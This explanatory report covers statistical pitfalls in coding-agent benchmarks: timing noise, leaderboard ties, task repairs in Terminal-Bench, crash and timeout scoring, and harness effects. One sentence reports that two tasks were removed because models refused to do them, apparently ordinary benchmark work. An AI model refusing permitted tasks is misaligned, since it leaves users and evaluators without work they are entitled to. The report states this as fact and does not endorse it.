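Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and an agent's change reduces this to 95. Timings of each version have a standard deviation of 4 seconds. If an evaluator times each version once, the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 seconds, which is more than the 5 seconds saved. If the evaluator averages ten timings of each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls by a factor of √10 to 1.8 seconds.

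| Timings of each version | Standard deviation of the measured saving | Chance that the faster version looks slower | Chance of a statistically significant saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 s | 19% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.8 s | 0.3% | 80% |

If an evaluator times each version once, the slower one will appear faster almost one time in five. Timing each version ten times gives the customary 80% power to detect the difference, provided the evaluator already knows how noisy the timings are.

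A pass threshold makes results even harder to reproduce for programs close to it. Suppose a benchmark accepts any measured saving of at least 5%. A program whose true saving is exactly 5% would pass about half the time, no matter how often the evaluator repeats the timing. It would pass 12 independent replays in a row about once in 4,096 attempts. With ten timings per version, a program with a true saving of 8% would pass 95% of the time, but it would pass all 12 replays only 56% of the time. A program that saves 54%, like the median GSO patch, would almost never fail.

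GSO has a similar problem when it scores agents, because the threshold is the reference patch's speed. If an agent finds an equally fast solution, whether it counts as a success depends on timing noise. Patches that come close to the reference aren't rare. On 57 of the 411 SWE-fficiency tasks that remained after the audit, none of ten public agents matched the reference, but on 27 of those 57 the best patch reached at least 90% of the reference's speedup.

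### Four remedies and their costs

Benchmark designers can avoid many of these problems by keeping only tasks with a speedup well above the noise, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but the smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. Reducing GSO from 102 tasks to the 39 that passed every replay would raise the standard error of a 50% pass rate from 5 percentage points to 8. Writing workloads that spend more time in the slow code would be better, but that takes work for every task.

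*Reserved cores* keep other sandboxes off the processors during a measurement. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) gives each program eight cores of its own and 32 GB of memory. *Accelerate Bench* also leaves the second hardware thread of each reserved core unused, because two threads on one core slow each other down. But reserving cores leaves hardware idle. In Li and colleagues' tests, strict reservation completed only a tenth to about a quarter as many tool calls per hour as TideSand. An evaluator can save money by reserving cores only for the final scoring, as long as the agent doesn't rely on its own timings while it works. On optimisation tasks the agent usually does rely on them, so its timings need protection from other sandboxes too.

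*Interleaved measurements* alternate between the original program and the new one. Suppose a neighbour slows the machine by 10% for the second half of a test. If the evaluator times the original program from the example ten times and then the new version ten times, the new version averages 104.5 seconds against 100 and looks slower. More repetitions in the same order won't correct this. If the two versions alternate, the new version averages 99.75 seconds against 105, and the saving is again 5%. FrontierRefactor and *Accelerate Bench* both alternate the versions. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) runs both versions on the same inputs in the same order.

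The original program has to run again for every submission, which at least doubles measurement time. If the submitted program is ten times faster, the original takes up about 91% of that time. Many benchmarks also add warm-up runs. Zhang and colleagues let each application run for 90 seconds before taking three measurements, to keep start-up effects out of the results.

Alternation doesn't cancel all interference, because a short burst of load may hit only one of the two versions, and a shortage of memory bandwidth slows the version that moves more data by a larger amount. *Accelerate Bench* combines reserved cores with alternation, and its typical speedup measurement still varies by about 3%. Unchanged programs measured between 0.923 and 1.017 times their own speed. Judging the same finished programs again changed an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points. Scores from complete new runs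 of two agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points, so even here most of the variation seems to come from the agents, although three runs of each allow only a rough estimate.

The easiest remedy is to measure *CPU time*, the seconds that processors actually spend on a program, instead of *wall time*, which also includes waiting. The operating system already records CPU time, and it excludes time spent waiting while other programs use the processor. But CPU time misses some improvements in speed. If an agent spreads 80 seconds of work evenly over eight cores, the user gets the result in 10 seconds, but the CPU time is still 80 seconds. Removing a needless wait for the network doesn't reduce CPU time either. Other programs can also still raise a program's CPU time by pushing its data out of the cache. CPU time is therefore safer as a limit on how much an agent may compute, as in the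 flight-delay trials, than as a score for how fast its program is.

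## Close ranks and changing tasks on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Leaderboard ranks don't show how close the scores are. In early September 2026, the top four entries on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard scored 87.4%, 87.0%, 86.7% and 86.7%. Anyone choosing an agent from that list needs to know whether the top entry would also come first on other tasks of the same kind. The tasks also keep changing. In 2026 the maintainers repaired almost a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, replaced the whole task set, and then revised the replacement.

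### Neighbours that chance could swap

A re-analysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 data covers 52,104 trials by 26 agents and compares all 325 pairs of agents. For 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the difference in pass rate could be due to chance. The nine agents in ranks 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Across all 325 pairs, however, about 250 (77%) differed significantly, so the leaderboard separates strong agents from weak ones well enough.

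The method, a *task-clustered bootstrap*, simulates a different selection of tasks. The analyst computes each agent's pass rate on each task, then draws 89 tasks at random from the 89, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks appear two or three times in the new set, and about 33 don't appear. The analyst calculates the difference between two agents on this set, then repeats the process thousands of times. If the same agent leads in nearly every set, its lead doesn't depend on a few favourable tasks. "Clustered" means that all of a task's trials are included or left out together.

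If all 26 agents were equally good, testing all 325 pairs at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 16 false positives. The re-analysis therefore used the *Benjamini-Hochberg correction*, which keeps the share of false positives among the significant differences to at most 5% on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its position divided by 325. The last p-value below its limit and all those before it count as significant. About 250 differences did, so the final limit was about 0.038, only slightly stricter than 0.05. The correction is therefore not the main reason that neighbouring agents on the leaderboard look alike.

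Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reached a similar result with a different test and 61 Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions. They randomly swapped two agents' names on individual tasks many times to measure how large a score gap chance would produce if the agents were equally good. They then grouped the agents into *tiers*, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The top ten agents formed a single tier, and none of the 45 pairs within it differed significantly.

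Tiers are less misleading than ranks, but their borders are somewhat arbitrary. The last agent in one tier and the first in the next may be practically tied, because the test compares each of them only with the leader.

### What 445 trials are worth

Terminal-Bench calls for at least five trials per task, or at least 445 trials across 89 tasks. How much these trials reveal depends on how much of the variance comes from the choice of tasks and how much from luck within each task, which the formula in the first section separates.

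Suppose an agent always solves a quarter of the tasks, never solves another quarter, and solves the remaining half with a probability of 50%. Its average pass rate is 50%. The tasks it always or never solves lie 0.5 from that average, so

Var(pᵢ) = ½ · 0.5² = 0.125.

Only the coin-flip tasks add luck, so

mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = ½ · 0.25 = 0.125.

With five trials per task, the standard error is √(0.125/89 + 0.125/445), or 4.1 points.

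| Trials per task | Spread on the same 89 tasks (points) | Standard error for tasks of this kind (points) | Result if all trials were independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |

Treating the 445 trials as independent gives a spread of 2.4 points. That is too high for repeat runs of the same 89 tasks, where the spread is 1.7 points. It is much too low for results on other tasks, because a fifth trial of a task that the agent always solves adds no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

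Real agents seem to be at least as consistent as this imaginary one. Differences between tasks make up 0.5 of the total variance in the example, and between 0.5 and 0.8 in the public data for the agents with enough trials to measure it. At 0.8, the standard error with five trials per task would be 4.9 points, and unlimited trials would reduce it only to 4.7. The re-analysis found that ignoring the clustering would have roughly halved the width of the confidence intervals.

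Some of this uncertainty cancels when two agents attempt the same tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) shows the usual calculation. It averages each agent's three trials of each task, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of tasks. The remaining uncertainty comes from luck and from tasks that suit one agent better than the other.

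### A missing difference is not a tie

The 75 inseparable pairs may still differ, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming computer games, has 84 tasks, about as many as Terminal-Bench 2.0, and gives each agent 16 trials per task. Even so, the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is 9.2 points for the median pair of models. By the power formula, that corresponds to a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference. An agent with a real lead of 1 point would then score lower than its rival on nearly 40% of such benchmarks.

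Two agents with the same score may still differ in ability. With a standard error of 3.3 points, an observed gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of 6 points in either direction.

The first and fourth entries on the 2.1 leaderboard differ by 0.7 points, and proving that the first is really better would take far more tasks than anyone has written. Detecting such a gap would require about 14,500 tasks if the noise is like that of the median pair in *OpenGameEval*, or about 6,600 if it is like that of the least noisy pair.

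Showing only a model's best result causes a related error. Epoch AI's model pages take Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from the leaderboard and list each model's result with the harness that scored highest with it. Suppose a model has four equally good entries, and luck moves each score by 1.7 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average, so models with many entries have an advantage over models with one.

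If pass rates don't separate two agents, other measurements may. Six of the agents in the top tier that Dong and colleagues found publish their token counts, and the highest median count per trial was 7.3 times the lowest. For the four agents that the researchers could price, the median cost per trial ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

Some tests also discard information. In the task query-optimize, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The verifier measures the running time but records only whether it is below a threshold. Dong and colleagues counted 18 tasks of this type among the 89. They ran four models on 13 of them, three times each, and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on pass rate. All three passed portfolio-optimization every time, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold and the other two models' was 1.3-fold. Over all 13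 tasks, a score based on the measurements separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for the pass rate. The evidence for the extra separation is weak, since the difference disappears when only passing trials count. Keeping the measurements also can't help with the other 71 tasks, where a solution is usually just right or wrong.

### Defects in 28 of the 89 tasks

A trial can fail because the task is faulty, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Before its release in November 2025, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated checks and attempts to cheat the tests. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then audited the whole benchmark and found defects in 28 tasks, which the maintainers corrected in version 2.1 in May 2026.

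The audit relied partly on agents. One collected the task files, old trials and user reports. A second looked for defects and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The maintainers decided which repairs to accept. The published precision and recall imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually changed. Human review was necessary because the agents missed eight tasks that needed changes, and some of the 15 they flagged that were left unchanged may have been false alarms.

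| Type of defect | Tasks affected | Example | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Something outside the task changed | 12 | overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Unsuitable environment or too few resources | 8 | crack-7z-hash | 75.0% | 86.7% |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because some tasks had several defects. In query-optimize, for example, the verifier required the agent to leave the database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but the instructions didn't include this requirement. For polyglot-c-py, the maintainers changed only the tests and the pass rate rose by 75 points, so agents had apparently been producing valid solutions that the old tests rejected.

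Repairs can also lower scores. In overfull-hbox, a faulty build left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, and it accepted solutions that the repaired version rejects. Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, though most of these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

Five of the 28 repaired tasks account for most of the change. Their average pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, which adds 3.4 points to a score on 89 tasks. All 28 together add 4.2 points. An agent's gain therefore depended largely on whether it was capable of solving those five. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, while the two weakest of the 19 agents scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks are hard, so the repairs do little to raise the score of an agent that can't solve them anyway.

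A change of 12 points is about five times what luck alone would produce between two sets of 445 trials, so the repairs clearly matter for absolute scores. They matter less for the order. The rank correlation of 0.958 is easier to interpret in places. For n agents that each move by dᵢ places, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

With n = 19, a correlation of 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to 48, so a typical agent moved about 1.6places, and none moved more than three. Either version can show whether an agent belongs near the top or the bottom, but someone choosing between the second and the fourth may get a different answer depending on the version.

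It isn't clear how many of those moves the repairs caused, because neighbours are so close that repeating the old version would also have swapped some of them. Dong and colleagues checked this on SWE-bench Verified, where stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. Correcting the results reversed 8 of 18 pairs of neighbours with unequal scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. The stricter tests did help by narrowing the top tier from 23 agents to five.

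There can also be more than one correct way to repair a faulty task. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai usually rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. The maintainers of 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because added instructions can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also made the sandboxes compatible with Claude Code, and by its own measurements these environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. There are now three versions of the same 89 tasks, so a score means little unless its publisher says which version it used.

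### Timeouts and crashes in the score

Simon Willison, a software developer, tallied 10,947 public trials in *Terminal Bench 2.0 — Analysis* (2026). The agent ran out of time in 1,596 of them (14.6%), and 122 (1.1%) ended in another error, such as a sandbox that failed to start.

Terminal-Bench keeps timed-out trials and grades whatever the agent has left in the sandbox. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of these trials passed, for example because the agent had finished the work but was still checking it. In one Harbor record, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 ran out of time in three of its five trials on the task adaptive-rejection-sampler but averaged 0.60, so at least one of the three must have passed. If the benchmark failed every timed-out trial, an average score would fall by very roughly 1.7 points.

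Excluding timeouts from the score would be hard to justify, since the time limit is part of the task. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that would have led the original Terminal-Bench leaderboard. It had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed five. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks and shortened it for three. The maintainers removed the score and asked for a new run. With the correct limits, the agent still came first.

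How evaluators count crashes hardly matters if crashes are rare. If an agent passes 60% of the trials that finish and 1% of its trials crash, counting the crashes as failures lowers its score to 59.4%. But crashes can be far more common before evaluators clean up their data. When Buchanan and colleagues studied why agents fail, they kept only passes, wrong answers and timeouts. They discarded infrastructure errors, which made up roughly 27% of the original trials. At that rate, counting crashes as failures would lower the score from 60% to 43.8%.

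In Willison's tally, the agent Crux with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 272 of 445 trials, or 61.1%, but its average reward is 67.0%. This is probably because the calculation skips about 39 trials that have no score. Crux ranks tenth among the 27 entries, but it would rank 16th if the trials without a score counted as failures. That difference of six places is larger than any agent's move after the repair of 28 tasks.

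Dropping crashed trials can also favour an agent if the crashes happen mostly on hard tasks. Imagine that half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 90% and a crash rate of 2%, and the other half are hard, with 30% for both. The agent's pass rate without crashes would be 60%. Three ways of counting give three scores:

| Treatment of crashed trials | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 54.6% |
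| Drop them and pool all remaining trials | 65.0% |
| Drop them, average within each task, then average the tasks | 60.0% |

Pooling trials inflates the score because more of the hard trials are lost. Averaging within each task first gives every task equal weight again, as long as each keeps at least one finished trial. *AgentRewind* (2026), which tests a recovery system for agents, drops trials that ended in a connection error or a killed process, and confirms that every run still covers all 82 tasks. Averaging within tasks still fails if crashes depend on the agent's approach. For example, an agent that often runs out of memory because it installs large packages would be scored only on the trials in which it didn't run out.

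Evaluators can avoid the problem by repeating crashed trials until each task has five complete ones. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* says that submitters may add a second job that reruns failed tasks. This is harmless if they rerun only trials in which the test system failed. If they also reran wrong answers, the score would rise even if they kept both results. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task in a single trial, rerunning the task once when the agent fails and averaging the two results raises its expected score from 50% to 62.5%.

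### A new task set and eight hours per task

Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 made it easier, and the leading agents' scores were soon too close together. In July 2026 the maintainers released Terminal-Bench 3.0, with 74 harder tasks. On version 2.1, with both models running in Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points. On version 3.0, it led by 12.7 points.

Version 4.0 followed in August and has 66 tasks. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They repaired 19 others and used Segato's method to recalibrate the limits on memory, processors and time. Every task now allows eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

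The changes affected agents very differently. These are the scores of six agents whose model and harness appear on both leaderboards:

| Agent | 3.0 (%) | 4.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 14.6 | 12.4 |

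GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 0.6 points on version 3.0 but trails it by 7.2 on version 4.0. Removing tasks can't fully explain this change. Fable 5 solved an average of 25.0 tasks per run on version 3.0, so even if it had failed all eight of the removed tasks, its score on the other 66 would have been only 37.9%. The rest of the change must come from the new limits, the repaired tasks, luck, or different model settings. The two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

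Sonnet 5's low score may also be partly due to how it was run. The maintainers noticed that it used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum reply length. They hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer replies.

Removing saturated tasks makes the gaps between agents look wider without making them more certain. If two agents both solve a task every time, dropping it doesn't change the difference in how many tasks they solve. The difference in percentage points grows slightly because there are fewer tasks in total, but the noise grows by the same factor. The benefit is that evaluators no longer pay for trials whose results they already know.

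### Version numbers for old trials

Since version 4.0, the benchmark's version number has shown whether old trials must be rerun, must be regraded, or can be kept. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* applies the same rule to each task separately. If an update changes the instructions of three tasks and the verifiers of five, an evaluator has to rerun only the three and regrade the five. The whole benchmark's version number depends on the largest change to any task.

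Since version 3.0, the verifier has run in its own container, which makes regrading practical. When a trial ends, the system saves the agent's output, such as a program, a database or a trained model, and passes a copy to the verifier. If someone later finds a fault in the tests, the maintainers can regrade the saved output without paying for new tokens. Regrading was of little help in the move from 3.0 to 4.0, because the eight-hour limit changed the conditions for every task.

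A score upgraded in this way combines old trials with new ones, and the service behind the model's name may have changed in between. A score of 60% could then come from two slightly different systems, one tested in July on most tasks and the other in December on the rest. Publishing the date of each trial would let readers see whether a score mixes trials from different periods. Rerunning a few unchanged tasks along with the changed ones would also show whether the model still performs as before.

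More frequent updates don't make the task set larger, and scores from 66 tasks are less precise than scores from 89. In the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard with 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. That margin covers only run-to-run variation. The published scores are consistent with five trials on each of the 66 tasks, or 330 in total. With that many trials, run-to-run variation can't produce a standard error above 2.6 points at this score, so the 3.1 is probably a 95% margin.

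The variance formula then shows how much is missing. A margin of 3.1 points means that the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 330 · (0.031/1.96)², or 0.083. The total variance of a single trial is 0.648 · 0.352, or 0.228, which leaves 0.146 for Var(pᵢ). The full standard error is

√(0.146/66 + 0.083/330) ≈ 0.050,

and the 95% margin for tasks of this kind is almost 10 points, three times the published one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 61.8%. That gap of 3 points is too small to be significant even on the same 66 tasks, where the two published margins combine to 4.2 points.

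## One model in several harnesses

Leaderboards often list one model several times, in different harnesses. In the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 data, the two entries for Claude Haiku 4.5 are 22 points apart. Repairing 28 tasks changed every agent's score by less than that. But researchers who run one model in several harnesses themselves usually find much smaller gaps, many no larger than the difference between two runs of the same setup.

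### What a harness changes

The table shows some ways harnesses differ. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. *kw-bench* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model in four harnesses, including the ones Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models.

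| Part of the harness | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of them with every model call, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800 | Liu and Han |
| Tools | mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line; the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files | Liu and Han |
| Edit format | Codex normally lets the model write free-form patches, but DeepSeek's connection didn't support this | *kw-bench* |
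| Long conversations | mini-SWE-agent keeps everything until the context window is full; the other two compact the conversation | Liu and Han |
| Retries | Claude Code asks the model to continue a reply that hit the length limit; OpenCode doesn't | Liu and Han |
| Self-checks | OpenHands-SDK has explicit verification steps | Vats and Golev |
| Stopping rule | Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns; OpenCode had only the general limit of 15 minutes | Vats and Golev |
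| Reasoning effort | Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at high effort in Terminus 2 and at the default effort in Gemini CLI | Buchanan and colleagues |

Many of these choices make little difference to a strong model. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line, or used a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of one harness across 176 settings. A planning step helped weaker models solve more tasks, but mostly reduced the cost of running stronger ones. Managing long conversations mattered more when the context window was smaller, mainly because it kept trials from running out of context.

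### How shortening old output turns a fail into a pass

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) measured the effect of running out of context on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions would fill four fifths of that window before the agent had read any code.

Lewis compared two versions of one harness. The control version keeps the whole conversation and ends the trial when the context window is full, even if the patch is unfinished. The modified version starts shortening old tool output once the prompt fills half the window. It leaves the four newest outputs complete and cuts older ones to their beginning and end, with a length limit that halves each time an output's age doubles.

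If an agent reads several long files before it edits anything, the control version keeps them in the conversation until they fill the context window. The trial then ends without an edit, so the failing tests still fail. In the modified version, the harness shortens the older files in the conversation, which leaves the agent room to write and test a fix. In one recorded trial on django-11211, the harness cut an output from 26,684 characters to 512. Across the 169 tasks, agents averaged 39 turns in the modified version and 19 in the control version.

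| Window (tokens) | Solved, control | Solved, modified | Only control solved | Only modified solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

Each version attempted each task only once per window, but luck alone would rarely produce a split of 34 to 5. The advantage disappears with the largest window. The modified harness seems to help by removing an obstacle that a larger window removes more effectively.

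Lewis tested a package of changes. The modified harness also warns the model when it repeats itself without making progress, and it corrects a few predictable command errors. If these additions mattered much, they should have helped with the largest window too. The package also transferred to other models without retuning. With the small window, Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. Nemotron's increase from 16 to 25 could be due to chance.

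### Leaderboard gaps of up to 22 points

The re-analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the previous section also compared entries that use the same model. The last column of the table shows the average gap that luck alone would produce between equally good entries, assuming each score varies by 1.7 points from run to run, as in that section's example.

| Model | Harnesses | Best minus worst (points) | Expected from luck (points) |
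|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The differences among Gemini 3 Pro's four entries could easily be due to chance, but the gaps for the two Claude 4.5 models can't be. Other benchmarks show large gaps too. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Chance is least likely to explain the gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found for Devstral-2, whose ten-run averages in the two harnesses were almost 29 points apart.

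Researchers disagree on whether the harness matters as much as the model. *How good is your harness?* analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are included, since adding one model weaker than the rest would raise it. The Harbor analysis also assumes that a harness adds the same number of points to every model, so it doesn't show when a harness helps one model and hurts another.

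### Small gaps in controlled comparisons

Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and ran each combination of model and harness once per task.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate (%) | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
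| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48 | 28,000 | 18 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | 841,000 | 26 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | 1,148,000 | 22 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 38 | 37,000 | 25 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 843,000 | 24 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 1,547,000 | 27 |

The largest gap in pass rate is 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. Zero is well inside the other intervals. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of failures lists 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax M2.5, but a pass rate of 38% means 19.

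OpenCode's token count per solved task is about 40 times Goose's, but much of this difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figures work out to only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, including failed trials. That is less than the 800 tokens of fixed text that mini-SWE-agent sends with every call, and Goose also had to send a long set of instructions and the conversation so far. Its count therefore probably omits most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev name differences in token accounting as one possible cause, though they consider the fortyfold ratio robust. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals Vats and Golev calculated in the same way, is only 1.4 to 1.8.

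Other studies also find that the harness affects cost more than success, but the cost differences are smaller. In *HarnessTax* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and pi. Success rates hardly changed with the harness, while costs differed up to fivefold. Fuentes Leone (2026) reports in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* that Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of about 97% in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in pi. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex cost about twice as much as a basic harness on 100 tasks, with similar accuracy.

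Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, a control that most harness comparisons lack. The table gives average pass rates on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human reviewers estimated would take a developer more than an hour.

| Model | Claude Code (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 1.1 |
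| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.2 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 1.7–2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.9 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 3.2–4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.3 | 38.9 | 34.8 | not priced |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | not priced |

No harness is best for every model. When Liu and Han changed the harness, a median of 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail, the same as when they simply repeated a run. Changing the model switched 26%.

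On 445 other SWE-bench tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In 34 of its OpenCode trials, a reply hit the length limit and ended the trial, and 33 of those trials failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation that the limit lowered the model's score, but the rise could be luck (p = 0.076).

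The repeated runs also showed that one apparent difference between harnesses was a false alarm. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as a harness effect.

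Several other comparisons use recent models:

- In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests everyday tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 63 in pi and 53 in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about 36 in pi and 42 in Claude Code.
- *EvoX* (2026) compared six harnesses on 691 combinations of task and model. Its developers' own harness came first with 56.2%, but its lead over pi was only 0.3 points, or about two combinations.
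- Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran the model Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, which scored between 50.0% and 66.7%. With only 30 trials each, 12 equally good configurations would typically show a gap about that large.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Leaderboard entries are not a random selection of harnesses, because a company that builds a harness has little reason to submit it unless it beats the standard one. The company can also study the agent's failures on the public tasks before it tries again. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated search for harness improvements that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Part of a gain like this may not carry over to other tasks.

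*Harness or Model?* (2026) avoided this problem by using 80 private tasks. It found no clear difference in success between harnesses made by the models' developers and a neutral one. But its confidence intervals were 11 and 17 points wide, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage.

Models can also become tuned to a harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on recorded runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when used in another, while versions without that training varied far less. Controlled studies may miss this effect because they often use models that were not trained for the harnesses being compared.

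A large gap can also come from a poor connection between harness and benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. Z.ai's compatibility fixes for Claude Code, mentioned in the previous section, raised the model's score by almost the same amount. If Claude Code was the lower-scoring harness, compatibility problems could explain nearly all of that gap.

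Unequal budgets also produce differences in scores. If Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher in Terminus 2 than in Gemini CLI, its higher reasoning effort in Terminus 2 may be the reason. *Macaron-V1* (2026), which introduces a new model, reports the best of up to three attempts on one coding benchmark and compares it with scores from a public leaderboard. By contrast, Liu and Han used the same step limit for all three harnesses and the same effort setting wherever they could choose one.

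Many controlled studies are small, so they can also miss real differences. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, HarnessTax used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts per task. If luck affects scores as much as in the previous section's example, comparing two harnesses for one model on one of these samples can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. Easy tasks also hide differences, since a score like Fable 5's 97% leaves hardly any room for a better harness to raise it.

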